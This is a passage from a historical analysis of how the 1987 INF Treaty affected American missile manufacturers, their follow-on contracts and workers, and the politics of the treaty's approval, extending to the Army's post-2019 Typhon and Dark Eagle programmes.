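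Small suppliers were in a weaker position than either the prime contractors or their employees. As General Dynamics prepared to sell its missile business, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Convair had 600 local suppliers and subcontractors, which had provided $57 million of work, an average of about $95,000 each. According to the paper, small businesses were the most likely to suffer if Convair left, even though Convair's own payroll was much larger.

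After the treaty, a machine shop that made an airframe part common to the GLCM and the Navy's Tomahawk could go on selling it. A shop that made a fitting for the GLCM's launch vehicle, or parts only for the Pershing II, had no Navy version to supply instead. It might have lost much of its income, and its owner would have had more reason to resent the treaty than anyone at Martin Marietta's headquarters. But a shop with a $95,000 order could not afford a lobbyist in Washington. Its natural representative was the prime contractor, which the treaty barely affected.

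### The cuts they already expected

The companies had been preparing for a much larger loss of business since before the treaty was in sight. In June 1986, a year before Gorbachev's final concession, defence executives in California told the Los Angeles Times that layoffs would come in 1987 or 1988. Harry Biederman, chief economist at Lockheed, thought his company alone might cut 10,000 jobs or more in the state. William Taft, the deputy secretary of defence, said companies would do well from existing orders for two years, but that nobody could do anything in 1988, when those orders ran out.

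Reagan asked Congress for $320 billion for defence in fiscal 1987, and lobbyists expected it to approve about $295 billion. The Air Force's comptroller said a cut of that size would take $8 billion to $9 billion from his service, mostly from research and purchasing. The Air Force's order for ground-launched cruise missiles that year was worth a little over 1 per cent of that loss.

Some people at the time thought the industry was exaggerating to protect its budgets. A forecaster at the University of California, Los Angeles, expected aerospace employment in the state to rise until the end of 1988, and Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst, said the Pentagon had more money in reserve than it could spend. The yearbook figures support the executives' claim that government orders were falling, though the fall was gradual. New orders from the US government fell from $68.0 billion in 1986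 to $64.9 billion in 1987, the second annual fall in a row, while orders from airlines and other customers pushed the industry's total to a record. The Aerospace Industries Association expected employment to start falling in 1988. The one-year fall in government orders was about twelve times what finishing both the Pershing II and the GLCM would have cost.

Individual contracts shrank too. General Dynamics cut 600 jobs at its Pomona missile unit in November 1988, after its backlog of Standard missiles, a ship defence weapon, fell by 370 in one year, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the same year the Navy cut its order for the company's Phalanx gun from 80 to 36. So one division lost about as many jobs to ordinary Navy purchasing decisions as the whole Pershing programme may still have supported.

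Much larger losses followed. Defence contracts peaked in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Agrees to Buy Convair Missile Units*, and General Dynamics cut thousands of jobs over the next few years. By October 1993 Martin Marietta had bought General Electric's aerospace business, and the combined company employed about 94,000 people, which was about 46,000 fewer than the two had employed in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The end of the Cold War accounts for much of this. Nobody in 1987 could have predicted the scale of the losses, but the companies could see that business was heading down.

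The Army had finished buying the Pershing II by 1987, so Martin Marietta had neither a factory full of people building it nor a product the government could plausibly buy again. Rockwell had both in 1986, when it was about to lay off 6,800 people as B-1 bomber production wound down, and it lobbied intensively to sell the government more of the aircraft. A shrinking market might have made the missile companies fight harder if their contracts had had years to run, since each remaining contract becomes more valuable when new ones are scarce.

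The companies also had to choose which programmes to defend in a year of cuts, because even a big company's executives can ask the same senators and generals for only so many favours. In 1986 McDonnell Douglas had far more reason to defend its C-17 cargo plane than its share of the remaining GLCM work, which was worth perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars. The C-17 was a $34.5 billion programme that would employ 13,000 people in Long Beach and Torrance, and Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, doubted that Congress would let production start.

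## How other contracts replaced the banned missiles

McDonnell Douglas could concentrate on the C-17 partly because the treaty left the rest of its missile business alone. The treaty also spared General Dynamics's other missile work, and both companies kept making a nearly identical version of the GLCM for the Navy in the same factories. Martin Marietta had no version of the Pershing II that the treaty allowed, but it had large contracts for other missiles and for space rockets. In December 1987 all three companies had plenty of follow-on work, meaning new or continuing contracts that occupy the same firm, plant or staff when production of a weapon ends. Much of that work disappeared within five years.

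### The twin that stayed legal

The treaty spared the GLCM's makers because it banned only ground-launched missiles, and the Navy's Tomahawk was launched from ships and submarines. Convair lost one of its two customers for the design, but it could keep building the same airframe for the larger one, the Navy.

The Tomahawk was still in large-scale production at the end of 1987, according to the Aerospace Industries Association, and the Navy was finding new uses for it. On 3 November, five weeks before the signing, a version that scatters small bombs over several targets made its first flight with live munitions.

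The order numbers suggest that the treaty had little effect on the two companies' production. The Navy and the Air Force together ordered 400 missiles for fiscal 1987. By fiscal 1990 the Navy alone was ordering 400 a year, and Congress had authorised the same number every year through 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Convair Gets Big Order to Replace Tomahawk Missiles Used in War*. The Navy's increase therefore made up for the missiles the Air Force had stopped buying.

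This may be a coincidence. The Navy was building a stockpile, which reached about 2,000 missiles before the 1991 Gulf War, and it could have planned the increase before anyone expected a treaty. Either way, the two companies had as many airframes to build in 1990 as in 1987.

How the Navy divided its orders mattered much more to each company than the GLCM did. General Dynamics received 280 of the 400 missiles in fiscal 1990 and 160 in fiscal 1991. That drop of 120 missiles was larger than the Air Force's whole GLCM order for 1987. Managers were used to swings of this size and usually won back the larger share a year later, so they had little reason to treat the end of the GLCM as an emergency.

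The Air Force planned to give the Navy $114 million of GLCM parts, which shows how much the GLCM had in common with the Navy's Tomahawk. The transfer would slightly hurt the manufacturers, because the Navy would not have to buy those parts from them. The Energy Department, which was responsible for the nuclear warheads, rebuilt the Pershing II warheads as a version of the B61 aircraft bomb and stored the GLCM warheads. Government weapons plants did this work, so it brought no business to the missile factories.

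### The Advanced Cruise Missile

General Dynamics was also developing the Advanced Cruise Missile, a nuclear weapon for bombers. The treaty did not cover it because it was launched from aircraft. It had a longer range than the Air Launched Cruise Missile, which Boeing built after beating General Dynamics' Convair division for the contract. The new contract brought Convair back into that market.

In November 1987, a few weeks before the signing, the Air Force named McDonnell Douglas as the second source. The timing is weak evidence that this was compensation for the GLCM, because the Pentagon had already named a second source for the Tomahawk years before the treaty. The decision also hurt General Dynamics, which had lost GLCM work too and now had to compete for orders after being the only supplier.

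According to the Los Angeles Times, about 2,500 people at Convair worked on the new missile by January 1992. That was probably at least five times as many as had worked on the GLCM there. Few of the new missile's jobs existed in 1987, when it was still in development, but Convair's managers could expect them. In December 1987 the Navy also chose General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to jointly develop a new attack aircraft, which became the A-12.

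### Martin Marietta's other programmes

Martin Marietta had to rely on other products. The table draws on 1987 company fact sheets in the Reagan Library and on the Aerospace Industries Association's report for that year.

| Programme | Martin Marietta's work | Position in late 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead intercontinental missile | Assembly, testing and support | 30 missiles in their silos, 18 of them ready for use |
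| Small ICBM, a mobile intercontinental missile with one warhead | Assembly, testing and support, and building the section that carries the warhead | In development, with flight tests due in early 1989 |
| Titan IV, a heavy space rocket | Building and launching it | Order raised from 10 rockets to 23 |
| Titan II, a retired nuclear missile | Converting it to launch satellites | 13 conversions under contract, with launches planned into 1995 |
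| Strategic Defense Initiative | Research on interceptors, tracking and aiming | $3.7 billion from Congress for the whole programme, against a request for $5.2 billion |

The Titan II shows how a company could earn money from a missile after the military retired it. By late 1987 the Air Force had taken all of its Titan IIs out of service, and Martin Marietta had a contract to convert some into satellite launchers. The fact sheets list 13 conversions, while the trade association lists eight, perhaps because it counted only rockets on which work had begun. The INF Treaty ruled out converting the Pershing II in this way because crews had to destroy its rocket stages.

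Congress could still shrink the missile defence work, and it did so in the weeks around the signing by approving $3.7 billion, 29 per cent less than Reagan had requested. At the end of the year, officials were still working out which projects would be affected. Reagan had promised the Denver engineers in November that he would not trade their work away to the Soviets, but he could not guarantee that Congress would fund it.

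Nearly all of this work was also far from the people who had built the Pershing II. Martin Marietta ran its intercontinental missiles, Titans and space-based defence research from Denver, about 2,500 kilometres from the Orlando group that handled the Pershing. Shareholders could regard a Titan IV order as a replacement for the Pershing, but a machinist in Florida would have had to move to Denver to work on it.

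Orlando had Army work of its own. The Los Angeles Times' *Martin Marietta Gets 2 Army Weapons Contracts* reported two orders, totaling $122 million, for 3,600 Copperheads, which were laser-guided anti-tank shells. The orders extended production into 1990 and were worth about three years of the procurement and research money that the Army still expected to spend on the Pershing. The Copperhead and the Pershing required some different skills, but they had the same customer and local management.

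Hercules, which made the Pershing II's rocket stages, also worked on the Peacekeeper and was developing the third stage of the Small ICBM. In September 1987 it announced a full-scale ground test of the new motor, with about 20 more tests to follow. Rocket motors for long-range missiles were similar enough to the Pershing's that a propellant company could move people between them.

### Work that went to rivals

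The Army's next ground-launched missile, the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), had a different prime contractor, the aerospace and steel group LTV. ATACMS was a conventional missile with a range well below the treaty's 500-kilometre floor. At the end of 1987 LTV was preparing for 35 test flights, and by October 1988 an LTV official expected a first production contract within 60 days, according to Aviation Week (1988). The same issue reported that workers near Frankfurt had cut nine Pershing II launchers into scrap the week before.

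The Army had begun LTV's missile programme before the treaty and for a different purpose. But the treaty left LTV as the maker of the Army's longest-range missile, a position Martin Marietta had held since the early 1960s. The follow-on work benefited the Army but did nothing for Martin Marietta, which had lost its missile.

Martin Marietta lost another large competition in the week before the signing. Since March 1985 it had been one of two companies doing preliminary design work on the living quarters and laboratory of NASA's planned space station, and it had bid to build them. On 1 December 1987 NASA chose a team led by Boeing. The defeat was unrelated to the treaty, and Wall Street analysts still recommended the company's shares two weeks later. The loss shows that Martin Marietta's managers were used to losing work they had spent years preparing for, and that they responded by bidding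 for other contracts.

### How long the replacement work lasted

The replacement work continued for about four years after the signing, until the same easing of relations with Moscow that had produced the treaty ended much of it. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 1992, President Bush stopped further purchases of the Advanced Cruise Missile, cancelled the Small ICBM and ended production of the Peacekeeper. These were the main nuclear programmes on which General Dynamics and Martin Marietta had been relying.

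The effect on Convair was gradual at first. The administration expected to save $1.3 billion between 1993 and 1997. Convair had built only 128 of the 420 Advanced Cruise Missiles already ordered and was competing with McDonnell Douglas for another 120, so its spokesman, Isabel, could tell workers that they had about two years. But Convair had already cut 275 jobs, most of them held by engineers and office staff, in November 1991, when the Pentagon withdrew money for a secret version of the missile. Its civilian work was shrinking too. Orders for the airliner fuselages it made for McDonnell Douglas had slowed, and Convair had announced 500 layoffs in that business.

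In May 1992, before its orders ran out, General Dynamics agreed to sell its missile business to Hughes Aircraft, a subsidiary of General Motors, for $450 million in shares. The Los Angeles Times called this the first big reorganisation of the industry in response to a shrinking defence market. The sale covered about 9,600 employees, 4,500 of them at Convair in San Diego. About 2,500 of the Convair employees made the Advanced Cruise Missile, whose contract was due to end in August 1993, and the other 2,000 made the Tomahawk.

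Hughes soon told city officials at a meeting that the Tomahawk work would leave too, for either Tucson or Pomona, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2,000 Jobs Will Be Shifted From San Diego by Hughes*. San Diego stood to lose all 4,500 of its missile jobs in about a year. Lee Grissom, president of the local chamber of commerce, left the meeting believing that General Dynamics had decided before the sale to move the cruise missile work to Pomona and had not told the city. The machinists' union, which represented 1,200 of the Tomahawk workers, was not at the meeting.

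The sale and the job losses had causes other than the treaty. Both companies had far more factory space than the Pentagon's orders could fill, and General Dynamics wanted to leave the missile business altogether. But the follow-on work protected General Dynamics better than its San Diego machinists. The Tomahawk contract moved with the business to a new owner, and General Dynamics was paid for it. Navy orders had kept the machinists employed when the GLCM ended, but they later lost their jobs even though the Navy was still buying.

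The replacement work was short-lived, but this did not affect the treaty's approval because the companies had to judge the treaty by the orders they expected at the time. When the Senate voted in May 1988, the Advanced Cruise Missile and the Small ICBM were both in development and looked likely to provide years of production. If Bush's cuts had come four years earlier, General Dynamics would have had more reason to resist the loss of the GLCM, although it would still have had the Tomahawk.

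The Tomahawk lasted longest partly because the military used it in war. American ships and submarines fired 291 in the Gulf War, and the Pentagon ordered replacements for all of them in addition to its regular purchase. Convair received $181 million for 208 missiles. The Advanced Cruise Missile and the Small ICBM were purely nuclear weapons and had no similar source of demand, so companies that replaced one nuclear missile with another were exposed to the same political change a second time.

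### The ground launch in 2019

The Tomahawk passed through several owners but stayed in service. Raytheon bought the Hughes missile business in 1997 and still makes the Tomahawk. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995 to form Lockheed Martin. When the INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which had inherited much of the 1987 builders' business, were among the Pentagon's main missile suppliers.

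On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon launched a Tomahawk from the ground on San Nicolas Island, off California. It flew more than 500 kilometres and hit its target, according to PBS's *Pentagon conducts test of previously banned missile* (2019). A Pentagon spokesperson told Jane's that the Navy and the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon unit that looks for new uses for existing weapons, had fired it from a Mark 41, the vertical launcher on the Navy's warships.

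The treaty would have allowed the Navy to test a Tomahawk on land from a fixed test launcher. But the Pentagon described the launcher used in the 2019 test as mobile, which made it the kind of weapon the treaty had banned. In effect the test recreated the GLCM, and *Let's Talk About The Post-INF Treaty U.S. Test* (2019), on the military news site TWZ, noted that the two missiles were related.

The return to land-based missiles took longer than the sixteen days between the treaty's end and the first test. According to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout*, Pentagon officials had said in March that they would test a missile once the treaty lapsed, so they had at least five months to prepare. The test showed only that a Tomahawk could fly from a launcher on land, which the GLCM had demonstrated in the 1980s. The Army still had no unit equipped with the weapon and no launcher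 it could use in the field.

### The billion dollars in new contracts

Campaigners argued in 2019 that missile makers were already making money from the end of the treaty. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and the Dutch peace group PAX counted more than $1 billion in new American missile contracts in the three months after President Trump announced in October 2018 that the US would leave the treaty. Beatrice Fihn, the international campaign's leader, said Congress should investigate lobbying by Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, according to Shephard Media's *Missile contracts surge as US exits arms treaty* (2019).

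Don't Bank on the Bomb, PAX's project on companies that make nuclear weapons, published the underlying list in *Over USD 1 billion in new missile contracts* (2019). It has 106 contracts with six companies, worth about $1.12 billion in all. Raytheon had 44 contracts worth $537 million, Lockheed Martin 36 worth $268 million and Boeing four worth $245 million.

The total is probably right, but it is weak evidence about the treaty. The Navy awarded all the contracts, and the treaty had never restricted its ship-launched and submarine-launched missiles. The list covers missiles of any range, and the campaigners acknowledged they could not tell whether all the contracts were for new nuclear weapons. It includes 14 contracts with Northrop Grumman worth a total of $2.7 million, an average of less than $200,000 each, which more likely paid for parts or services than for missiles.

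A bigger problem is that the period ended on 21 January 2019, before the United States began its formal withdrawal in February and more than six months before the treaty lapsed. During that time the United States was still barred from producing a ground-launched missile in the banned range. The campaigners also gave no figure for an earlier period, such as the same three months of 2017, so readers cannot tell whether $1.1 billion was unusually high for a Navy that buys missiles every year.

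The contracts could have been an indirect response to the withdrawal, if officials expected a more hostile world and bought more weapons of every kind, but the list can't show that either. It is better evidence of how much missile business had been available outside the treaty all along than of lobbying, since companies win contracts whether or not they press for a treaty to end.

### New ground-launched missiles in late 2026

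The Army now has two weapons that the treaty would have banned. Typhon, a trailer-mounted launcher built by Lockheed Martin, fires the Tomahawk and the SM-6, a Navy missile originally designed to shoot down aircraft. Dark Eagle is a new missile that releases a glider able to manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. Both carry conventional warheads, which the treaty did not exempt.

Typhon is mostly existing Navy equipment on wheels. Both of its missiles come from Raytheon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Typhon Mid-Range Capability (MRC) System* (2026). The Drive's *Army Fires Tomahawk Missile From Its New Typhon Battery In Major Milestone* (2023) reported that the launcher is derived from the Mark 41 and the fire control system from one used on Navy warships. The Army accepted its first battery, with four launchers, in December 2022.

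By October 2026 the Army had created four Typhon batteries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Europe Typhon battery fired first Tomahawk on Sept. 28* (2026), and it plans five. The Army has kept a Typhon launcher system in the Philippines since April 2024, despite China's objections, and fired a Tomahawk there for the first time on 5 May 2026, as The Straits Times' *US Army fires first Tomahawk from Philippines in exercise* reported. It has also sent Typhon systems to Australia and Japan.

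Europe, where the United States stationed the original missiles, has so far received none. In July 2024 the American and German governments agreed to begin temporary deployments of such weapons to Germany in 2026. The Pentagon cancelled that plan in May 2026 (Slayton, 2026, *Pentagon cancels planned deployment of long-range missile unit to Germany*), and the battalion that would have gone fired its first Tomahawk in California in September instead. In July the German government confirmed its interest in buying Tomahawks and Typhon launchers, according to *Tomahawk teď jezdí po silnici* (2026) on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, but it has not said how many or where they would go.

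The Army has asked for $2.7 billion to buy Typhon equipment in fiscal 2027. In nominal dollars, that is more than the entire Pershing II programme had cost by September 1987, although prices have nearly tripled since then. Congress may not provide it all. Only $370 million is in the regular annual budget, and the other $2.33 billion is mandatory spending, for which Congress would have to pass a separate law.

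Dark Eagle has taken much longer. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are developing the missile, which has a reported range of about 2,800 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026). The Army planned to have a first battery in 2023, but test flights failed in October 2021 and June 2022, and production problems followed the first full success in June 2024. On 19 November 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the programme, said that the first battery was complete and ready to deploy, according to UA.News' *US Army says first Dark Eagle hypersonic battery is ready* (2026). Bloomberg had reported a month earlier that it was not. Lozano did not directly dispute this, and he did not say when or where the battery's status had changed.

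### Whether the substitutes made the ban easier to reverse

The surviving Tomahawk line made it much easier for the United States to field a ground-launched cruise missile again. The Army had its first Typhon battery 40 months after the treaty ended because the missile was already in production and the Navy had a launcher to adapt. Dark Eagle had no missile already in production to build on, and its first battery took more than seven years. Martin Marietta's Pershing line had closed three decades earlier, and no related missile allowed by the treaty had kept its tools in use and its engineers employed.

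The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because a manoeuvring hypersonic glider is harder to build than either of the missiles banned in 1987. The Army might have produced an ordinary ballistic missile sooner, but it would still have needed a new design and a new production line, whereas Typhon needed no new missile.

The United States could have put a Tomahawk on a truck at any time after 1991 but chose not to for 28 years, so its ability to return to the weapon does not explain its decision to do so. Anderson and Nelson (2019) argue in *The INF Treaty* that Russia's violation brought on the crisis, and that the treaty was already under strain because other countries had acquired missiles of the banned ranges and the Cold War consensus on arms control had broken down. The United States publicly accused Russia of cheating in 2014 and stayed in the treaty for another five years.

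The substitutes may have helped the treaty to last that long. Lieutenant Colonel Derek Bartlett, who commands the European Typhon battery's battalion, said in 2026 that if the Army wanted to strike a target at these distances, it could ask the rest of the military, usually the Navy. As long as the Navy had enough ships and submarines in range, the ban did little to limit American commanders. It limited them more when they began to plan for a war with China, which was never bound by the treaty and had built up missiles of this kind. Without substitutes, the ban would have been harder to reverse in 2019, but American officers would also have had more reason to demand its end in the 1990s.

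The companies' interests also changed. In 1987, the Tomahawk gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a reason not to fight the ban. By 2019, Raytheon was making the missile and had reason to welcome the ban's end, since the Army could become a new customer. There is no good evidence that Raytheon pushed for the withdrawal, but a company that already has a missile and a prospective buyer needs less persuading to support it than one that would have to develop a missile first.

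Negotiators could have closed this route only by banning the Tomahawk from ships and submarines too, but the United States refused to discuss sea-based missiles throughout the talks. Under such a ban, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas would have lost the Navy's much larger orders as well as the Air Force's, and it was the Navy orders that made the treaty easy for them to accept.

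## Why politics left little room for opposition

Martin Marietta had no Navy orders to soften the loss of the Pershing II, but it had little chance of stopping the treaty. The US government, the missile's only customer, had proposed the ban and, with one interruption, stood by it for six years. When the Senate took up the treaty in January 1988, the serving military leadership, nearly all Democrats and most Republicans supported it. Every Western European government also supported it, at least in public.

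### The zero option

In a speech at the National Press Club on 18 November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel deployment of the Pershing II and the GLCM if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. The offer became known as the zero option. *The Reagan Record on National Defense and Arms Reduction* (White House Office of Public Affairs, 1988) calls it the basis of the treaty.

The idea came from Europe, where Helmut Schmidt, then the West German chancellor, proposed a "zero solution" early in 1981, according to *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Dallas, 1989), a critical history by an American Army officer. The peace movement also had a claim to it. On the evening of the speech, Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to the campaigner Mary Kaldor that the administration had taken the idea from her movement's banners, which read "No Cruise, No Pershing,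 No SS-20".

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who had fought earlier arms agreements as a Senate aide, turned the idea into American policy. He extended it to the SS-20s in Asia, because a mobile missile aimed at China could still threaten Europe. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, wanted to let the Soviets keep some SS-20s while NATO deployed enough missiles to match their warheads. Time magazine reported that Reagan preferred Perle's version because it was bold and simple. Haig's plan would have kept some American missiles in service and some work for their manufacturers, while Perle's would leave them none if Moscow accepted.

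Perle did not think much of the missiles. Dallas quotes him calling NATO's 1979 decision a "marginal military fix" and mocking the idea of spending billions on 572 weapons. Martin Marietta would therefore have had a hard time persuading him, the official who did most to shape the government's offer, that the Pershing II was worth saving.

Several people who went along with the zero option expected Moscow to refuse it. Time's *A New Numbers Game* pointed out that it asked the Soviets to give up more than 1,000 warheads already in place in return for 572 American ones on missiles still in testing. ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), an oral history of American diplomacy, includes a recollection that people saw the proposal as an attempt to sabotage the talks. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, an essay that draws on interviews with Reagan's officials, reports that Thomas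 Graham, a senior official at the American arms control agency, said much the same. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted that she had accepted the zero option hoping the Soviets never would.

Other officials denied that the offer was a trick. Perle remembered having trouble selling it to his boss, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted the missiles deployed and "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". Reagan seems to have meant what he said. In his diary, he recorded asking Russia to join in the "total elimination" of these weapons and noted how well the world had received the speech (Reagan 1981, *Diary Entry 11/18/1981*).

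The manufacturers had little reason to object to the zero option in 1981. If Moscow refused, as most people expected, the offer would make the deployment easier to defend in Europe and the orders would continue. But the Pershing II was still at risk. In the summer of 1982 Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, worked out a private compromise with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. According to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, Nitze would have given up the Pershing II and kept a force of cruise missiles. The compromise collapsed, and in March 1983 Reagan set the zero option aside and proposed equal numbers on both sides. Even so, Martin Marietta could read in a news magazine that the government's negotiator had been willing to give up the company's missile before the first one reached Germany.

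The Soviets were slow to accept the zero option. Perle told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that they first bargained more or less on that basis at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, when they still tied it to limits on SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. George Shultz, who had succeeded Haig, thought it would be "political dynamite" for the United States to reverse itself then. A company that opposed the ban after that point was asking Reagan to withdraw an offer he had broadcast worldwide.

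### A weapon meant for trading

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds, or threatens to build, partly to trade it away. American politicians began to talk about weapons in these terms as soon as Reagan made his offer. Jim Wright, the Democratic majority leader in the House of Representatives, urged his party to back the missile programme so as not to undercut the president, according to The Press' *Reagan missile offer ‘made in good faith’* (1981). Jack Edwards, a Republican, described the B-1 bomber as one of the chips Reagan should have when he negotiated.

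Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, later said in remarks published by the History News Network that an official needed a plausible case for deploying the missiles in Europe. The most plausible, he said, "is that you're willing to do away with it".

This argument helped the manufacturers while the missiles still needed funding and bases, but it worked against them in 1987, when Reagan could say that the missiles had done their job. The Soviet Union had agreed to remove missiles carrying over 1,600 warheads, while the deployed American missiles carried about 400. Anyone who wanted to keep the Pershing II had to explain why the United States should turn down a four-to-one trade.

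Martin Marietta, which built the Pershing, could also take some credit for the treaty. Vice-President George Bush said in 1988 that there would have been no treaty if the United States had not deployed the missile. *The Pershing Missile: Peace Through Strength* (2020), a Lockheed Martin company history, quotes the remark and calls it a fitting tribute. The book shows how the builder's successor wanted people to remember the missile 33 years after the treaty, but it is no evidence of what managers thought at the time. Still, Martin Marietta could have made the same claim in 1988, and campaigning against the treaty would have undermined it.

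The White House insisted in 1988 that SDI was "not a bargaining chip", the same promise Reagan had made to Martin Marietta's engineers in Denver. The company's SDI work therefore had a better future than its missile programme, which Reagan had offered to trade since 1981.

Opponents could have used the history of the missiles to challenge the bargaining-chip argument. NATO's 1979 planning document, which Dallas cites, said that arms control should not overtake deployment. The missiles were also meant to let NATO threaten Soviet territory from European soil, and removing the SS-20s did not make that purpose redundant. But according to Dallas, NATO's leaders had found it easier to justify the missiles to the public as an answer to the SS-20. Once the SS-20 was going, the leaders had no familiar argument left for keeping NATO's missiles.

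Wittner doubts that the missiles forced Moscow to concede. He gives more credit to the peace movement, and cites notes of a February 1987 meeting of Soviet leaders at which Gorbachev described his concession as a response to world public opinion. Either account left the manufacturers in a weak position, because the missiles had served their purpose if they had brought the Soviets to terms, and governments would have found them even harder to keep if the protesters had done so.

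### Protest and the allied governments

The European protests influenced American policy mainly through European governments, which had to face voters. Weinberger recalled that as the demonstrations grew, more defence ministers urged the United States to try harder to reach an agreement. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, said Western European governments were "scared to death" of their own publics. The Dutch government put off its decision on deployment until 1985 because it did not think parliament would approve.

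In the United States, protest affected funding for other missiles. Congress repeatedly rejected the administration's plans for the MX, the intercontinental missile later named Peacekeeper, and eventually paid for 50 of the 200 Reagan had proposed. McFarlane said that winning appropriations required political support, which in turn required a credible arms control policy. Shultz warned Reagan after the 1984 election that Congress would not fund key weapons without meaningful negotiations. Martin Marietta assembled the Peacekeeper, so it had reason to want arms control to look serious. Wrecking the treaty might have lost it votes for a missile worth more to it than the Pershing II.

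By early 1988 all Western European governments had officially endorsed the treaty, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Western Europe and the INF Treaty* (1988), a briefing paper for Republican senators. The paper also reported private doubts, mostly in defence ministries. Horst Teltschik, an adviser to Chancellor Kohl, worried that without the missiles the United States might hesitate to use its own long-range weapons to defend Europe. Seventy-three European political, military and intellectual figures signed an appeal in the Washington Post asking that the treaty be tied to cuts in Soviet conventional and chemical forces. Wittner describes the British and West German governments as particularly hostile to the missile ban until Washington pressed them to accept it.

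These doubts led to one proposal that would have suited Martin Marietta. When Gorbachev offered to ban shorter-range missiles as well, the West German defence minister, Manfred Wörner, argued that NATO should instead deploy more of them, including a proposed new model, the Pershing IB, which Martin Marietta would presumably have built. Dallas says that Wörner found little support among allied leaders, and in August 1987 Kohl promised to scrap even the old Pershing IAs. If the company ever had good reason to fight politically, it was probably over this proposal in Bonn, months before the Senate had a treaty to debate. Evidence that Martin Marietta lobbied there for the Pershing IB would do more to change the view that it was passive than anything from the hearings in Washington.

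The Republican paper also explained why defeating the treaty would not have saved the missiles. It said European and American officials agreed that if the Senate rejected the treaty, NATO would be unable to continue its deployments and public pressure might force it to withdraw the missiles already in place, while the Soviet Union kept its own. The Los Angeles Times' *For NATO Allies, Political Relief but Military Concerns* reported that NATO's defence ministers had already halted further deployments about two weeks before the signing. Manufacturers could therefore have helped defeat the treaty and still found no country willing to take more missiles.

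Politicians clearly believed that American voters liked the treaty. On 19 or 20 April 1988, less than seven months before all its seats were up for election, the House endorsed the treaty by 393 votes to 7, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The vote had no legal effect, because only the Senate can approve treaties, but few members of either party saw any advantage in opposing the treaty. In the 1984 campaign, Reagan's own strategists had regarded public fear of nuclear war as a serious weakness for him.

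### What the objectors said

The White House's *INF Ratification Plan* (1987), dated 31 December, set out the next month's activities in support of the treaty. Hearings opened on 25 January 1988. Shultz testified to the Foreign Relations Committee for a whole day, and Frank Carlucci, who had replaced Weinberger as defence secretary, appeared before the Armed Services Committee. The Intelligence Committee also reviewed the treaty.

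Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican leading the opposition, argued mostly about Soviet cheating. He suggested the Soviets had far more SS-20s than they declared, and pointed to disagreements among American intelligence agencies about the number. Edward Rowny, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, replied that the treaty also banned flight tests, so within a few years the Soviets could not be sure a hidden missile would work. Maynard Glitman, who had led the treaty negotiations, conceded that verification could never be 100 per cent certain. After 21 days of hearings, the Foreign Relations Committee concluded that the fear of undetected violations was "probably" unfounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*.

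Helms also complained that the treaty let both sides keep the nuclear material from their warheads. The Americans had asked for this provision, and officials said they wanted to avoid a shortage of the material and keep Soviet inspectors away from sensitive designs. Time's *INF Faces a Final Hurdle* remarked that Helms was willing to sound like a liberal if it slowed the treaty down.

Helms's best argument was that the Soviets could aim the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty did not cover, at the SS-20's European targets. The French foreign minister had made a similar point. Joseph Biden, a Democrat on the committee, dismissed Helms's charges as "red herrings" in the Los Angeles Times' *No Key Arms Pact Concessions, Negotiators Say*, but this argument had some merit. The administration's answer was separate talks on halving long-range weapons, which had not produced a treaty. Max Kampelman,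 the chief arms negotiator, warned that if the Senate made approval depend on other goals, "we may wind up having no agreement at all".

Former commanders made the military case against the treaty. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander for eight years until June 1987, said that it put Western Europe on a "slippery slope" towards losing its nuclear weapons, and urged the Senate to reject it. Haig, who had held the same command before becoming secretary of state, argued that it removed a vital part of NATO's deterrent before anyone had made sure that the rest was sufficient. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, supported the treaty but wanted the United States to reassure its allies that it would not remove all its nuclear weapons from Europe.

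The administration answered Rogers with testimony from his successor, General John Galvin, who told senators that he could still deter an attack and defend Europe without the missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Chief Endorses INF Treaty*. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote an article explaining why the chiefs supported the treaty. Harold Brown, who had been defense secretary when Rogers was Army chief of staff, also told senators to approve it.

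Galvin tied his support to modernising NATO's remaining nuclear weapons and its conventional forces, which he said could overcome the risks. The alliance already had a list of such projects, including a replacement for the short-range Lance missile, a new air-launched missile and better nuclear artillery shells. The Republican paper expressed doubt that European voters would accept them or that governments could pay. Still, a company that wanted new missile orders had more to gain from agreeing with Galvin than with Rogers.

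The objections reported from the hearings and the floor debate concerned Soviet honesty, the defence of Europe and the powers of the Senate, not factories, contracts or jobs. Arguing about jobs in Orlando would not have helped the treaty's opponents, because it would have made their national security case look like special pleading.

### How the Senate voted

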